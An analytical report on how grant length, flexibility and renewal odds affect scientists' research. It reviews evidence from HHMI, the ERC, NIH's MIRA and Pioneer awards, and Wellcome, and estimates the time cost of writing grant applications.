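Funding length varied somewhat within the sample. HHMI gave assistant professors an initial term of three years, associate professors five and full professors seven. But rank alone determined the term, so comparing these groups would not separate the effect of length from that of seniority. The three-year and seven-year groups also had only about 11 people each.

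### How far HHMI chose its success

Nintil mainly objects that the two groups were too different for any adjustment to make them comparable. The most successful investigator published 144 papers in the top 1% over a career, while the most successful prizewinner published 38, even though there were more than five times as many prizewinners. Much of the difference also predated HHMI's support. Before their appointment, investigators already had 2.3 times as many papers in the top 1% as prizewinners. Subtracting those papers from the career totals gives a ratio of about 3.0 afterwards.

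The weights depend on a statistical model that, by a standard measure of fit, explains only about 16% of who became an investigator. HHMI's panels had much more information, since they read nominees' plans and examined their work in depth. Nintil compares the problem with choosing fund managers by past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others have been lucky, and the lucky ones tend to do worse later. If HHMI's panels could distinguish skill from luck and the statistical model could not, the prizewinners with the highest weights would include more lucky researchers than the investigators would. Investigators would then outperform them even if the award had no effect. Nintil notes that the prizewinners' output of top papers did fall after the appointment date.

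The unweighted comparison over time gives an effect on papers in the top 1% that is less than half the size of the preferred estimate. Nintil treats the preferred method as more prone to bias from existing trends, but Azoulay and colleagues argue the reverse. Investigators were unusually productive just before HHMI appointed them, so a simple comparison with their earlier work would understate later gains. Both kinds of bias are plausible, and the data cannot show which is larger.

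Azoulay and colleagues offer some evidence that HHMI did not simply choose people who were already exploring. Before the appointments, the two groups worked on equally new topics and drew citations from equally varied journals. Universities also nominated candidates for a limited number of places, so adventurous scientists could not nominate themselves. Nintil replies that universities knew what HHMI liked. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that the panel was good at spotting people who were about to branch out.

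The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. According to MIT News, the 2009 version of the study included 92 holders of NIH's MERIT award, a grant for highly promising projects. Before adjustment, investigators had three times as many papers in the top 1% as the prizewinners, but only 50% more than the MERIT group. They had about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT group.

Nintil found more than 400 citations of the study but no attempt to find flaws in it. Nintil concluded that the data are compatible with a very large effect but too weak to establish one. That seems right, and the effect could also be smaller but still large enough to matter to a funder.

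Even if the effect is real, it might not hold if HHMI's programme were greatly expanded. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results come from exceptional scientists and may not apply to everyone eligible for a grant. HHMI's feedback also takes a lot of leading researchers' time, and its quality might fall if the programme grew. Azoulay told MIT News that the paper was "the first word on the topic, not the last" and did not conclude that NIH should turn itself into HHMI.

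### From five years to seven

HHMI lengthened its investigators' terms from five years to seven in the hope of encouraging risk, starting with 19 investigators appointed in 2018 from 675 eligible applicants. It kept its guarantee of two further years of support for anyone it did not renew. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* quoted HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, as saying that all scientists need time. Full professors in the 1993–1995 cohorts had also received seven-year terms, although ASCB, a society for cell biologists, described the 2018 group as the first to receive them.

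This change comes closer to isolating the effect of grant length than the 2011 study did. HHMI's previous cohort, in 2015, had 26 investigators who shared $153 million over five years, or about $1.2 million each per year. The 2018 cohort received about $8 million each over seven years, or $1.1 million per year. Annual funding therefore hardly changed, and both groups could choose their own projects. However, a comparison could detect only a large effect, because the two cohorts total just 45 people. The first seven-year terms also ended only around 2025, so citations to the later papers are still accumulating.

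HHMI has since extended the longer term to existing investigators. For example, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Chapman receives HHMI Renewal* (2022) reports a seven-year renewal for the neuroscientist Edwin Chapman. Support for each new investigator rose to about $9 million in 2021 and later to about $11 million. Applicants must now have held an independent faculty post for at least seven years, with no upper limit, so HHMI can judge them on a longer record than many investigators had in the 1990s. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can also ask for up to five years of funding as they leave, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase out and Gift Options*.

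## Five-year European Research Council grants and shorter project grants

Howard Hughes investigators can renew their appointments, so their funding can continue well beyond one term. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research in every field for the EU, awards grants of up to five years, after which researchers must compete again for a new one. Its records also include rejected applicants, a comparison group that the Howard Hughes study lacked.

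### What an ERC grant provides

The table gives the standard maximums for the ERC's main grants to individuals, taken from CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, and the ERC's *Advanced Grant* page. The ERC (2026) set the career windows for its 2027 competitions.

| Grant | Career stage | Maximum length | Maximum amount | Per year at full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Up to 10 years after the PhD | 5 years | €1.5 million | €300,000 |
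| Consolidator | 5 to 15 years after the PhD | 5 years | €2 million | €400,000 |
| Advanced | Established research leaders | 5 years | €2.5 million | €500,000 |
| Plus | Any | 7 years | €7 million | €1 million |

The maximum for a Starting or Consolidator Grant falls in proportion if the project is shorter than five years, so a three-year Starting Grant can normally pay at most €900,000. Applicants can ask for up to €1 million above the maximum for costs such as major equipment.

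The ERC selects proposals in two steps. In its early years, a panel of scientists first read a short proposal and a CV, and advanced just over a fifth of applicants. Outside specialists then reviewed the full proposals, the panel interviewed early-career applicants, and about half of the finalists won grants. The process now takes about ten months, according to an ERC guide.

An ERC grant is a project grant, but applicants choose the topic, and winners have a good deal of freedom over how they do the work and whom they hire. They have less freedom than HHMI investigators.

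ERC grants also have a much shorter effective horizon. In 2026 the ERC funded 421 of 4,807 Starting Grant proposals, or 8.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Starting Grants reshape research with €705m for early-career scientists*. If a grant holder had the same chance of winning each later five-year grant, they could expect 5/(1 − 0.088), or about 5.5 years of ERC funding. The same rough method gave about nine years for a new R01 holder and 20 for an HHMI investigator. Past winners probably have better odds than other applicants, but even a 30% chance would give only about seven years. The next Starting Grant call drew 7,710 proposals, and the ERC expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*.

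Since 2026 the ERC has also offered Plus Grants, which last four to seven years. A researcher can hold only one in a lifetime, and the ERC expects to award about 30 a year, compared with about 1,000 Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants. The first call closed on 2 September with 198 proposals, according to the ERC (2026). The call has a budget of €210 million, and the extra EU money that funds the scheme covers only 2026 and 2027, according to EU-Büro's *ERC Plus Grants*.

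A Plus Grant is capped at €7 million whether it lasts four years or seven, so applicants can accept less money per year in exchange for more time, as the professors did in the survey by Myers and Tham. Applicants' choices will show how much leading scientists value time, but not how longer grants affect their research, because people who ask for seven years probably have different projects in mind from those who ask for four.

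### Whom the panels chose

The main study of risk-taking under ERC grants is observational. In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) asked whether the ERC chose researchers with highly novel records, and whether a grant then led to more novel work. The figures below come from their working paper, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). Veugelers was a member of the Scientific Council, the ERC's governing body, from 2013 to 2018.

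The data cover 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013, when the ERC promoted "high-risk/high-gain" research as its mission. They include all 4,345 successful applications, 2,853 that failed at the second stage, and 2,838 that failed at the first. Most of the failed applications were randomly sampled, so Veugelers and colleagues weighted them to represent all applicants.

They had no access to the proposals or the reviewers' scores, so they judged applicants by their publications. An applicant counted as highly novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was among the most novel 1% in its field and year, according to the Wang score, which is based on citations to journals that no earlier paper had cited together. About 14% of applicants met this criterion.

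A single paper is weak evidence of a researcher's taste for novelty. The average applicant had published 18 papers in those five years. If each paper had an independent 1% chance of qualifying, about 17% of people with 18 papers would have at least one that did. Many of the researchers whom the study labels highly novel may have qualified by luck, which would make any real preference among panels harder to detect.

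Before adjusting for other characteristics, applicants with highly novel records won grants about as often as everyone else. But they were more likely to have a paper among the most cited 1%, and panels strongly favoured people with such papers. After adjusting for citations, number of papers, field, country and other characteristics, Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants with highly novel records were less likely to win. The table converts their estimates into chances of success, assuming someone with neither a highly novel record nor a paper in the top 1% has a 10% chance.

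| Applicant's record | Chance of winning a grant |
|---|---|
| Highly cited paper only | 20.5% |
| Highly cited and highly novel papers | 15.3% |
| Neither | 10.0% |
| Highly novel paper only | 7.2% |

The panels' workload is one likely reason. Each panel read 100 to 200 proposals in the first round, so its members may have relied on citation counts and journal prestige, and novel papers do badly on both at first. A record of novel work hurt applicants with a highly cited paper in the first round. It hurt applicants without one in the second round, when specialists from the applicant's own field assessed the proposals. Panels also usually looked for consensus, which is harder to reach on an unusual proposal.

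Veugelers and colleagues emphasise that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants, but the difference is small and could easily be due to chance. A 10% chance of success would fall to 6.8% for an early-career applicant and to 7.3% for a later-career one.

Researchers who do novel work did not seem to avoid applying to the ERC. Applicants' papers were among the most novel 1% almost exactly as often as papers worldwide. In *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021), Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin found that scientists who did novel work were more likely than others to apply to a Swiss programme for collaborative research, but reviewers gave them lower ratings and they won grants less often.

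### What winners and refused applicants published next

Veugelers and colleagues estimated the effect of winning a grant by comparing the five years before each application with the five years after. They measured how the chance of publishing a highly novel paper changed among winners, then subtracted the change among refused applicants. This removes any lasting difference between the groups, provided that both would have followed the same trend without the grant.

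The grant had no detectable effect among established researchers. Among early-career researchers, winners became more likely to publish highly novel work, relative to those who failed at the second stage. If 15% of these failed finalists had a highly novel paper before applying, which is close to the average for all applicants, the estimates imply the following shares.

| Early-career finalists | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
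|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 10.3% | 12.5% | +2.2 |
| Refused applicants | 15.0% | 11.4% | −3.6 |

The estimated effect is 2.2 − (−3.6), or 5.8 percentage points, and about 60% of it comes from refused applicants cutting back on novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that novelty is not rewarded. Finalists had come close enough to winning to try again, and about 37% of unsuccessful Starting Grant applicants reapplied. Someone planning to reapply has good reason to choose work that will produce solid papers before the next application.

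Whether that decline should count as part of the grant's effect depends on what winners would have done without the money. Suppose Ruth and Paul are both finalists, and only Ruth wins. Paul turns to safer work, while Ruth carries on as before. If Ruth would also have turned to safer work after a refusal, the grant protected her novel work, even though her behaviour did not change. But if Paul changed course because the refusal discouraged him, part of the gap between them is harm caused by losing. The study measures the effect of winning rather than losing, so its estimate combines the protection of winners with the harm to losers.

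The distinction matters to a funder that cares about research as a whole. If half of the finalists win, the figures in the table imply that the share of all finalists with a highly novel paper falls from about 12.7% to 12%. The grants could have protected the novelty of the winners' research without making the finalists' research more novel overall. The decline among refused applicants is uncertain, since it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

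Veugelers and colleagues' choice of comparison group may also have exaggerated the decline. They left out 340 failed applications from people who won an ERC grant within the next five years, because ERC money would have supported some of their later work. That was reasonable, but it removed some of the most successful refused applicants from the comparison. If those people kept doing novel work, leaving them out would make refused applicants seem to have cut back on it more than they really did.

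### How fragile the result is

The effect on early-career researchers disappears under several reasonable changes to the method. When Veugelers and colleagues counted papers in the most novel 5% instead of the top 1%, winners no longer did better than refused finalists, because both groups published more such papers after applying. The effect also disappeared when they used a version of the Uzzi score, which is based on unusual pairs of cited journals rather than entirely new ones. The effect appeared in the physical sciences and engineering but not clearly in the life sciences.

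Refused applicants may avoid only the most extreme novelty. Alternatively, the result may be partly due to chance, since the researchers tested two measures, two thresholds and several groups of applicants. A positive result in only one of many comparisons is weaker evidence than one that appears in most of them.

However, five years is a short time to see the benefits of a five-year grant. A winner has to hire a team, do the work and publish it, and the data on people who applied in 2013 cover only the four years after they applied. HHMI investigators began to publish more than similar prizewinners only after four or five years. Finding no effect among established researchers is therefore weak evidence that long grants don't help them.

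The ERC study also found no detectable effect on the chance of publishing a highly cited paper. Veugelers and colleagues conclude that ERC grantees' excellent citation records mainly reflect whom the ERC selects. The Howard Hughes study found its largest gains in highly cited papers, but its comparison group came from other competitions. The ERC result makes it more likely that selection explains part of those gains. The difference between the two studies could also reflect the funding, because HHMI provides more money each year and its investigators can expect to keep it for much longer.

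### The published version and the ERC's reply

The version published in *Economics of Innovation and New Technology* in 2025 replaced "risky" with "novel" in the title and abstract. "Novel" is more accurate, since the study did not measure how likely the research was to fail. Veugelers and colleagues also added a finding about where applicants worked. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, early-career researchers at top institutions were not penalized for novelty, perhaps because panels trusted those institutions.

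The two versions also describe the effect of the grants differently. The working paper's abstract reports that early-career winners did more novel work only when compared with applicants rejected at the second stage. But its detailed results also show a slightly smaller, statistically significant effect when winners are compared with all rejected early-career applicants. The published abstract reports a positive effect for early-career grantees without the restriction, which fits those results better.

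In 2025 the Science|Business news report *Funder has not lived up to its aim* presented the study as evidence that the ERC had failed to support novel researchers. Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied there that many such researchers do win grants and that their success rate is only slightly lower. She pointed out that the measure captures one kind of novelty, and that the authors had seen neither the proposals nor the panels' comments. She also suggested that the gap arises because proposals that span several fields do slightly worse at the ERC, and many applicants who cite unusual combinations of journals probably write such proposals.

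Leptin is right that the study does not show panels rejecting risky proposals. But "slightly lower" understates the difference if a record of novel work cuts a 10% chance to about 7%. She also wrote that established applicants face no penalty, but the working paper found a smaller, statistically significant one. She conceded some of the criticism in her reply. The ERC had decided that judging feasibility worked against high-risk projects, and had removed that criterion from the first step of its evaluation.

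### More time comes with more money

Even a solid effect of winning an ERC grant would not show that five-year grants are better than three-year grants, because Veugelers and colleagues compared winners with rejected applicants without recording what other funding either group had. Some rejected applicants probably held shorter national grants, some may have had no grant, and in some countries rejected finalists received money from a national scheme for runners-up.

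ERC grants are also hard to compare directly with ordinary project grants because they differ in more than length. Those in the study averaged about €2 million over five years, more than four times the total of a typical three-year NSF grant. An ERC grant also brings prestige and can help an early-career researcher win a permanent job. A rise in novelty might come from job security, which the survey by Myers and Tham suggests may matter more than grant length. It might equally come from the larger team or the freedom to choose a topic. These advantages could explain why the study found an effect only among early-career researchers, since most established ones already had secure jobs and other funding.

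Winners receive several advantages at once, so comparing them with rejected applicants cannot separate the effect of each one. To do that, researchers need to compare grants that differ in only one respect.

### Competitive and block funding in Japan

A 2018 study by Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh compared competitive project grants in Japan with block funding, which universities distribute internally. They used Uzzi's approach to measure the novelty of papers linked to each kind of funding.

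In their 2022 working paper, Veugelers and colleagues summarise the result as showing that competitive grants favour novel ideas from senior researchers and men over those from junior researchers and women. Franzoni and Veugelers instead summarise it as showing that block funding supported creative, interdisciplinary research more often than competitive grants did. The two summaries are compatible, since the first compares groups of researchers and the second compares sources of money, but they could lead to different policies. If competition mainly disadvantages junior researchers and women, a funder could reserve money for them and keep the competition.

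The study bears only indirectly on grant length. Block funding may give researchers longer support, but it also spares them from having to convince an outside panel, and that alone may be why they use it for unusual work. The comparison is also observational, and researchers may deliberately save their safest ideas for competitive grants and spend internal money on the rest.

### Project grants that differ in length

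The best test would compare project grants from the same funder that differ only in length. NIH regularly produces such differences. In 2015 it made 5,467 R01 awards, 80% of them for four or five years. Of the projects proposed for five years, it shortened 31% to four, according to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, a post on a Springer Nature website.

In the post, Michael Lauer, then NIH's deputy director for outside research, says that time predicts a grant's results at least as well as money does, but he gives no figures. The only study the post describes is the Howard Hughes one, which it dates to 2010, so the post contains no direct evidence on project grants of different lengths.

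Comparing NIH's shortened grants with the rest would not be enough either, because reviewers help decide which grants to shorten and may cut the projects they trust least. Grants that lose a year also usually lose money. A fairer test would need an NIH institute that shortened every five-year grant in a given year because its budget had fallen. Researchers could then compare its grantees with those who had similar review scores at institutes that made no cuts.

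Even that test might miss the effect. Myers and Tham estimate that extending grants from four years to five would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by only about one percentage point. A study would need roughly 40,000 researchers in each group, equivalent to several years' worth of R01 awards, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change. If the true effect were ten points, a few hundred in each group would be enough.

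Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, by contrast, moved toward longer grants. It had long allowed five-year project grants but usually awarded three-year ones. After a government-commissioned review in 2013 encouraged longer funding, four- and five-year grants rose from 11% of awards in 2012 to 40% in 2015. The post reports no comparison of the research before and after the change. Such a comparison would have to account for the type of research, because clinical and public health researchers were more likely to request longer grants.

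The change also shows how longer grants, which give their holders more security while they last, make new grants harder to win, both for other applicants and for the holders when they reapply. In 2015 the council made 516 project awards, averaging just under three and a half years, and its success rate fell to a record low of 13.7%. If all its grants had lasted three years at the same annual cost, the same budget would have supported about 600 new awards a year in the long run, for a success rate of about 16%.

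## Flexible awards to people from the NIH and Wellcome

A longer project grant still ties its holder to a project. In 2015 the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that funds basic biomedical research, launched the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which replaces a laboratory's separate NIGMS grants with a single award. MIRA lasts five years, only a year longer than most of the institute's R01s, but gives its holder far more freedom to change the work. Comparing the two should therefore show more about the effects of freedom than of length, although NIGMS also changed the amount of funding and the odds of renewal at the same time.

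### How MIRA differs from an R01

A MIRA supports a programme of research, which NIH's *PAR-23-145* (2023) defines as a collection of projects in the investigator's laboratory that are relevant to the institute's mission. Applicants do not have to list specific aims. Reviewers focus on the researcher's promise and past work instead of preliminary data and planned experiments, according to *Mixed feelings about MIRA*, the Genetics Society of America's report on the first round of awards. Holders must spend at least 51% of their research time on the programme and, with some exceptions, give up other funding from the institute.

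The table compares the two awards at NIGMS, using figures from NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) and the usual award lengths from GSA. The amounts are median annual direct costs, which exclude university overheads, for new awards up to 2021. The success rates are for fiscal 2021.

| | R01 | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 4 years | 5 years |
| Award to an early-stage researcher | $210,000 | $250,000 |
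| Award to an established researcher | $217,000 | $260,000 |
| Early-stage applicants' success rate | 17% | 42% |
| Renewal rate for researchers on their first grant | 33% | 72% |
| Renewal rate for established researchers | 48% | 94% |

MIRA is now the institute's main way of funding individual laboratories. In 2025 it supported more than 70% of the researchers NIGMS funded through R01s and equivalent awards, according to FASEB, a federation of US biological societies. The institute still offers it to early-stage and established researchers, and the current early-stage call has deadlines from October 2026 to February 2029.

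### Who gave up money

When NIGMS first presented MIRA, it said researchers would probably get less than they had received from several R01s, but the money would be more secure and they could spend it more freely. The first round was open only to people with at least two R01s or equivalent grants from the institute, or one worth at least $400,000 a year. Of the 710 researchers who qualified, 179 applied and at least 115 received an offer. The offers averaged 12% less than their previous funding from the institute, and some people reported cuts of 20% or more.

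GSA asked its members about the awards after hearing complaints. One member was "very happy to trade less funding for more stability of funding", and another could now make commitments to new postdocs near the end of a grant. Several thought R01s had made their research more conservative by holding them to their original aims. But more of the replies were critical, mostly of the size of the cuts. Some people expected to lay off staff, and some doubted they could carry out the research that reviewers had just praised.

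The cuts were especially hard on researchers who had to raise much of their own salary. Suppose Ruth has a budget of $500,000, including $100,000 of her salary, and NIGMS cuts it by 12%. If her salary stays the same, the $60,000 comes out of the other $400,000, leaving 15% less for staff and experiments.

Only a quarter of eligible researchers applied, which seems to support Myers and Tham's finding that professors value money well above time. But the rules also discouraged people from applying. Anyone whose R01 was about to expire had to choose between applying for a MIRA and applying to renew the R01, because NIH would not review two applications for the same research at the same time. Some who accepted a MIRA told GSA that they had no real choice, since their old grants would run out before they could win new ones. In 2016, NIGMS changed the timing so that more people could apply for a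 MIRA first and still apply to renew their R01 if they failed.

Most later applicants no longer lost funding by switching to a MIRA. NIGMS opened the scheme to people with a single R01 and generally paid them $250,000 a year if they had been receiving less. Among researchers who converted R01s to MIRAs in 2021, the median change in funding was a 14% increase. Those who had received less than $200,000 a year gained 28%, while those who had received $400,000 or more lost 11%. A typical biologist with one R01 could therefore get more money, time and freedom at once, which made MIRA more attractive but also made the effect of freedom harder to isolate.

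### The extra year and the odds of renewal

MIRA's high renewal rate adds much more to the time a researcher can expect to be funded than its extra year does. Suppose Paul has just won his first R01, which lasts four years, and has a 33% chance of success at every renewal. He can expect 4/(1 − 0.33), or about 6, years of funding. The table shows how that figure changes if NIGMS changes the grant length, the renewal rate or both.

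| Length of each grant | Chance of renewal | Expected years of funding |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 33% | 6.0 |
| 5 years | 33% | 7.5 |
| 4 years | 72% | 14.3 |
| 5 years | 72% | 17.9 |

Adding a year to each grant gains Paul only 1.5 years, while raising the renewal rate gains him more than eight. So a funder that wants researchers to plan further ahead may do better to renew more grants than to lengthen them, if it can afford to.

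The 72% renewal rate may not last, because it comes from the first small group of early-stage researchers to reach renewal. NIGMS funded only 29% of early-stage applicants in the rounds when it selected this group, compared with 42% more recently, so these researchers may have been unusually strong. The 94% rate for established researchers is even less representative, since all of them came from the rounds restricted to well-funded laboratories. But part of the difference from R01 renewal rates is deliberate. ASCB's *MIRA at three years* reports that NIGMS intended to keep renewal rates for MIRAs above those for R01s. NIH also expected a higher success rate because researchers would submit one application instead of several.

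NIGMS had also indicated that it would generally reduce a disappointing laboratory's award at renewal rather than end it. In 2021 only a handful of renewed MIRAs lost more than 1% of their budget, and the median award rose by 3%. Yet 14% of applications to renew a MIRA failed, and the failure rate was 28% among researchers who had won their awards early in their careers. Some of these applicants may have succeeded on a later attempt, but researchers with poor results could apparently still lose the whole award.

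### What MIRA holders published

NIGMS has compared MIRA holders with matched researchers on R01s. Robinson-Hamm (2022), in *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council*, reports that the initial analysis found more publications and citations among MIRA holders. Established researchers with MIRAs and early-stage researchers from the first rounds published significantly more papers a year than their R01 counterparts. Early-stage researchers from later rounds published at about the same rate as their counterparts, though they had had less time to publish.

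This was an observational comparison, and matching cannot remove every difference. MIRA reviewers examine a researcher's past work closely and may notice promise that does not appear in the records used for matching. People with many ideas outside their current project also have more reason to apply. Since MIRAs are larger on average, some of the extra papers may be due to the extra money.

More papers are not evidence of more risk, either. Someone who gives up a productive line of work for an untested one would probably publish less at first. This happened to some extent with HHMI investigators, whose output did not pull ahead for four or five years. A quicker rise fits the institute's other aim of saving researchers time. MIRA holders applied for fewer grants from other NIH institutes than the matched R01 holders, although some in the first round had feared that the cuts would force them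 to apply for more.

The pivoting measure, which compares the keywords on a researcher's papers with those on their earlier papers, would better test whether MIRA holders use their freedom. NIGMS could compare MIRAs with five-year R01s of about the same size, awarded to people with similar records. Length and money would then be roughly equal, so the main differences would be freedom and the prospect of renewal. The comparison becomes harder as MIRA grows, because the minority who still hold R01s may prefer them or have failed to win a MIRA.

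### Leaving a project that has failed

Freedom to change the work matters most when a project goes badly. Suppose Ruth starts a project that has a 70% chance of proving hopeless after two years. If she must keep to the plan, with two years left on a four-year grant, she can expect to waste 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 years. The expected waste rises to 2.1 years for a five-year grant and 3.5 years for a seven-year grant. If she can switch to other work, she wastes none of that time. A longer grant with a fixed plan protects her income for longer but also keeps her longer on a failed project.

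She could give up the grant and apply for another, but in 2021 NIGMS funded only 17% of established researchers' applications for new R01s. With those odds, she might sensibly carry on with work she no longer believes in. A flexible award removes that reason to continue, because she can admit the project has failed and keep her staff.

In practice, project grants can be more flexible than this, as Mario Capecchi found when he ignored NIH's advice. But he risked having no results from the projects NIH had approved, while a MIRA holder who makes the same choice stays within the terms of the award.

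Combining all of a laboratory's projects in one award also changes how much funding it loses when one project fails. Suppose Ruth has two risky projects, each with an independent 30% chance of success. If each has its own R01 and NIGMS renews only successful projects, she keeps 30% of her funding on average. If one award covers both and a single success is enough to renew it, she has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of keeping all of it. She can therefore take more risk with each project.

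She still has a 49% chance of losing all her funding under either arrangement, because that is the chance that both projects fail. With two R01s that end in different years, she would have some warning and time to replace the first. A researcher with a single award has no such protection unless the funder reduces the award gradually. The institute's policy of adjusting budgets at renewal is therefore important to the stability MIRA is meant to provide, and the freedom to switch projects cannot replace that policy.

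### The Pioneer Award

NIH had tried a more radical version of the same idea in 2004 with the Director's Pioneer Award. Researchers had complained that R01 applications discouraged risk by requiring detailed experimental plans and preliminary evidence of feasibility. The Pioneer Award drops both requirements. The first awards paid $500,000 a year in direct costs for five years, more than twice as much as a typical R01, but could not be renewed. Holders therefore had great freedom for five years and then had to compete for ordinary grants, while MIRA holders have good odds of continuing on the same terms.

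This difference could affect when people take risks. Early in the award, a Pioneer awardee can abandon a failed project and start another. By the fourth year, the same researcher needs results that will win an R01 and may return to safer work to get them, so the freedom to change projects does not by itself give researchers more time for risky work.

NIH commissioned an evaluation that compared the first Pioneer awards with three other groups. The table shows how well each comparison can separate the effect of the award from other differences.

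| Comparison group | What it holds roughly equal | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| 35 R01s held by similar researchers in similar fields | The researchers' characteristics | The size of the award |
| 30 random sets of R01s, averaging 85 grants each | Total spending | The researchers and the number of grants |
| 39 HHMI investigators appointed in 2005 | Freedom to choose the work | The prospect of renewal and the selection process |

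If Pioneers did better than similar researchers on R01s, the extra money could explain it. If they did better than a random set of R01s with the same total cost, NIH might simply have picked better scientists. Combining the two results would not fully solve the problem, because no group of similar researchers had similar budgets without the freedom. The HHMI comparison is between two flexible awards, so it cannot show whether flexibility is better than a fixed plan. If the two funders had chosen equally promising people, it would be more useful for judging whether freedom works without the prospect of renewal.

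### Wellcome's longer awards

Wellcome, a London-based charity that funds health research, gave researchers both freedom and a longer guarantee of funding. In 2011 it began replacing many of its project and programme grants with Investigator Awards, which lasted up to seven years and were worth up to about £3 million. Applicants set out the research questions they wanted to pursue over that time, and reviewers gave a lot of weight to their track record. Wellcome later closed the scheme to new applicants and in 2021 opened its Discovery Awards, which usually last up to eight years.

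There appears to be no controlled comparison of either scheme with shorter or less flexible grants. Comparing Investigator Award holders with other British scientists would have the same problem as the studies of HHMI and the ERC, because Wellcome chose people with excellent records and then gave them time, money and freedom together. The move from seven years to eight is not a good test of length either, because Wellcome changed its eligibility rules and priorities at the same time, and the first eight-year awards will not end until about 2030.

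### Do these awards favour people with strong records?

A funder that does not ask for a detailed plan usually has to judge applicants by what they have already done. The Pioneer Award did this partly by design. According to NIH, many researchers had argued that past innovation predicts future achievement and should count heavily in choosing exceptionally innovative projects. The danger is that someone with an equally good idea but a less impressive record will lose to a scientist who has already had several chances to succeed.

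MIRA's first round seemed to confirm this fear, since it excluded established researchers who did not already have a lot of money from the institute. Researchers also told GSA that the awards might go to only a few institutions. Others worried that if most holders kept their awards, people who missed out early in their careers would find it hard to get in later. If NIGMS supported 100 laboratories and all of them applied to renew every five years, a renewal rate of 45% would free 55 places each time, while 86%, the overall rate for MIRAs in 2021, would free only 14.

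NIGMS has responded mainly by separating applicants by career stage. Early-stage researchers have their own competition, and reviewers assess people seeking their first major renewal together. The institute did this partly because it had found that review outcomes differed by career stage and that the first renewal was particularly difficult. It also promised in NIH's *RFA-GM-17-002* to support at least as many researchers as before, and to maintain a range of scientific approaches, regions and institutions. Its cuts to the largest budgets help to pay for this.

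The results for young researchers are encouraging. In 2021 early-stage applicants were more than twice as likely to win a MIRA as an R01, and FASEB reports that the number of early-stage researchers with awards from the institute grew until 2023, then levelled off. Separate competitions do less for older scientists who have never held a major NIH grant. For several years they could not apply for a MIRA, because established applicants needed an existing grant from the institute. NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)* page, updated in May 2026, lists a call that now includes them, but they share it with established researchers who have longer records of NIH-funded work.

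## What frequent applications and funding gaps cost

NIGMS designed MIRA partly to save researchers from writing so many applications. Researchers on short grants must apply more often, and their funding can lapse at each renewal. Labs lose time and staff to both problems, even if grant length has no effect on what researchers choose to study.

### Time spent writing and reviewing

Australian health researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each project grant proposal they submitted to the National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012, according to a survey of 285 applicants in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013). New proposals took an average of 38 days, including 27 days of the lead researcher's time, and resubmissions took 28. All 3,727 proposals together took about 550 working years, and the salaries for that time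 equalled 14% of the scheme's budget. The council funded 21% of the proposals it reviewed.

Applicants who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding. Those who submitted several could not predict which ones the council would fund. Applicants estimated their time from memory, but they did so before they knew the results, so disappointment cannot have inflated their estimates.

US academics reported spending somewhat less time on proposals. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their applications for federal money between 2009 and 2012. An average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the other investigators 55, or about 21 eight-hour days in total. Again, time spent on a proposal was unrelated to success, but people who wrote more proposals won more money. In *If You Can't Measure It,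 You Can't Manage It* (2014), one researcher who logged the hours instead of relying on memory recorded 80 to 100 per proposal and found that reworking an old proposal saved almost no time.

The most recent large study, *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), also covers reviewers. It surveyed people involved in four schemes at two UK research councils in 2022 and 2023. Only 11% replied, giving 1,330 responses. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on an application, and co-investigators spent 6. Reviewers spent a median of five hours on each proposal, and panel members said they spent 33 hours preparing for a meeting.

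On average, each application cost about £24,000 in people's time, or 3% of the money requested. Because only 23% succeeded, the cost per award was about 13% of the award's value. Applicants bore 89% of that cost, and reviewers and panel members bore the rest, often in their own time. In *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* (2010), only 7% of 258 reviewers had protected time for the work.

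Grant size made little difference to how long an application took. The median was 15 days for both the smallest quarter of grants and the largest. A funder that replaced one six-year grant with two three-year grants would therefore roughly double the time researchers spend applying for the same money.

### The yearly cost of applying

Let d be the number of days an application takes, s the success rate and L the length of the grant in years. Each award requires 1/s applications on average, so the yearly cost in days per funded researcher is

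C = d/(sL).

This includes the time of people who applied and failed, so it is usually more than a grant holder spends personally.

| Days per application | Success rate | Grant length | Days a year per funded researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 5 years | 30 |
| 30 | 20% | 3 years | 50 |
| 30 | 20% | 1 year | 150 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 year | 2 |

The table exaggerates the advantage of long grants because it assumes that the success rate stays the same. Suppose a funder supports 600 researchers at a time on three-year grants. It makes 200 awards a year, and 1,000 people apply, so 20% succeed. If the funder switches to five-year grants, it can make only 120 awards a year. If 1,000 people still apply, the success rate falls to 12%, and the time spent on applications stays at 50 days per year of funding. That time falls to 30 days only if the number of applicants drops to 600. Grant holders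 would apply less often, but people without a grant would have no reason to apply less.

Australia's move towards longer grants illustrates the problem. At 34 days per application, applicants for the council's 2015 grants spent about 71 days a year for each researcher funded. Shorter, three-year grants would have taken the same time per funded researcher if the number of applications had not changed, because more applications would have succeeded.

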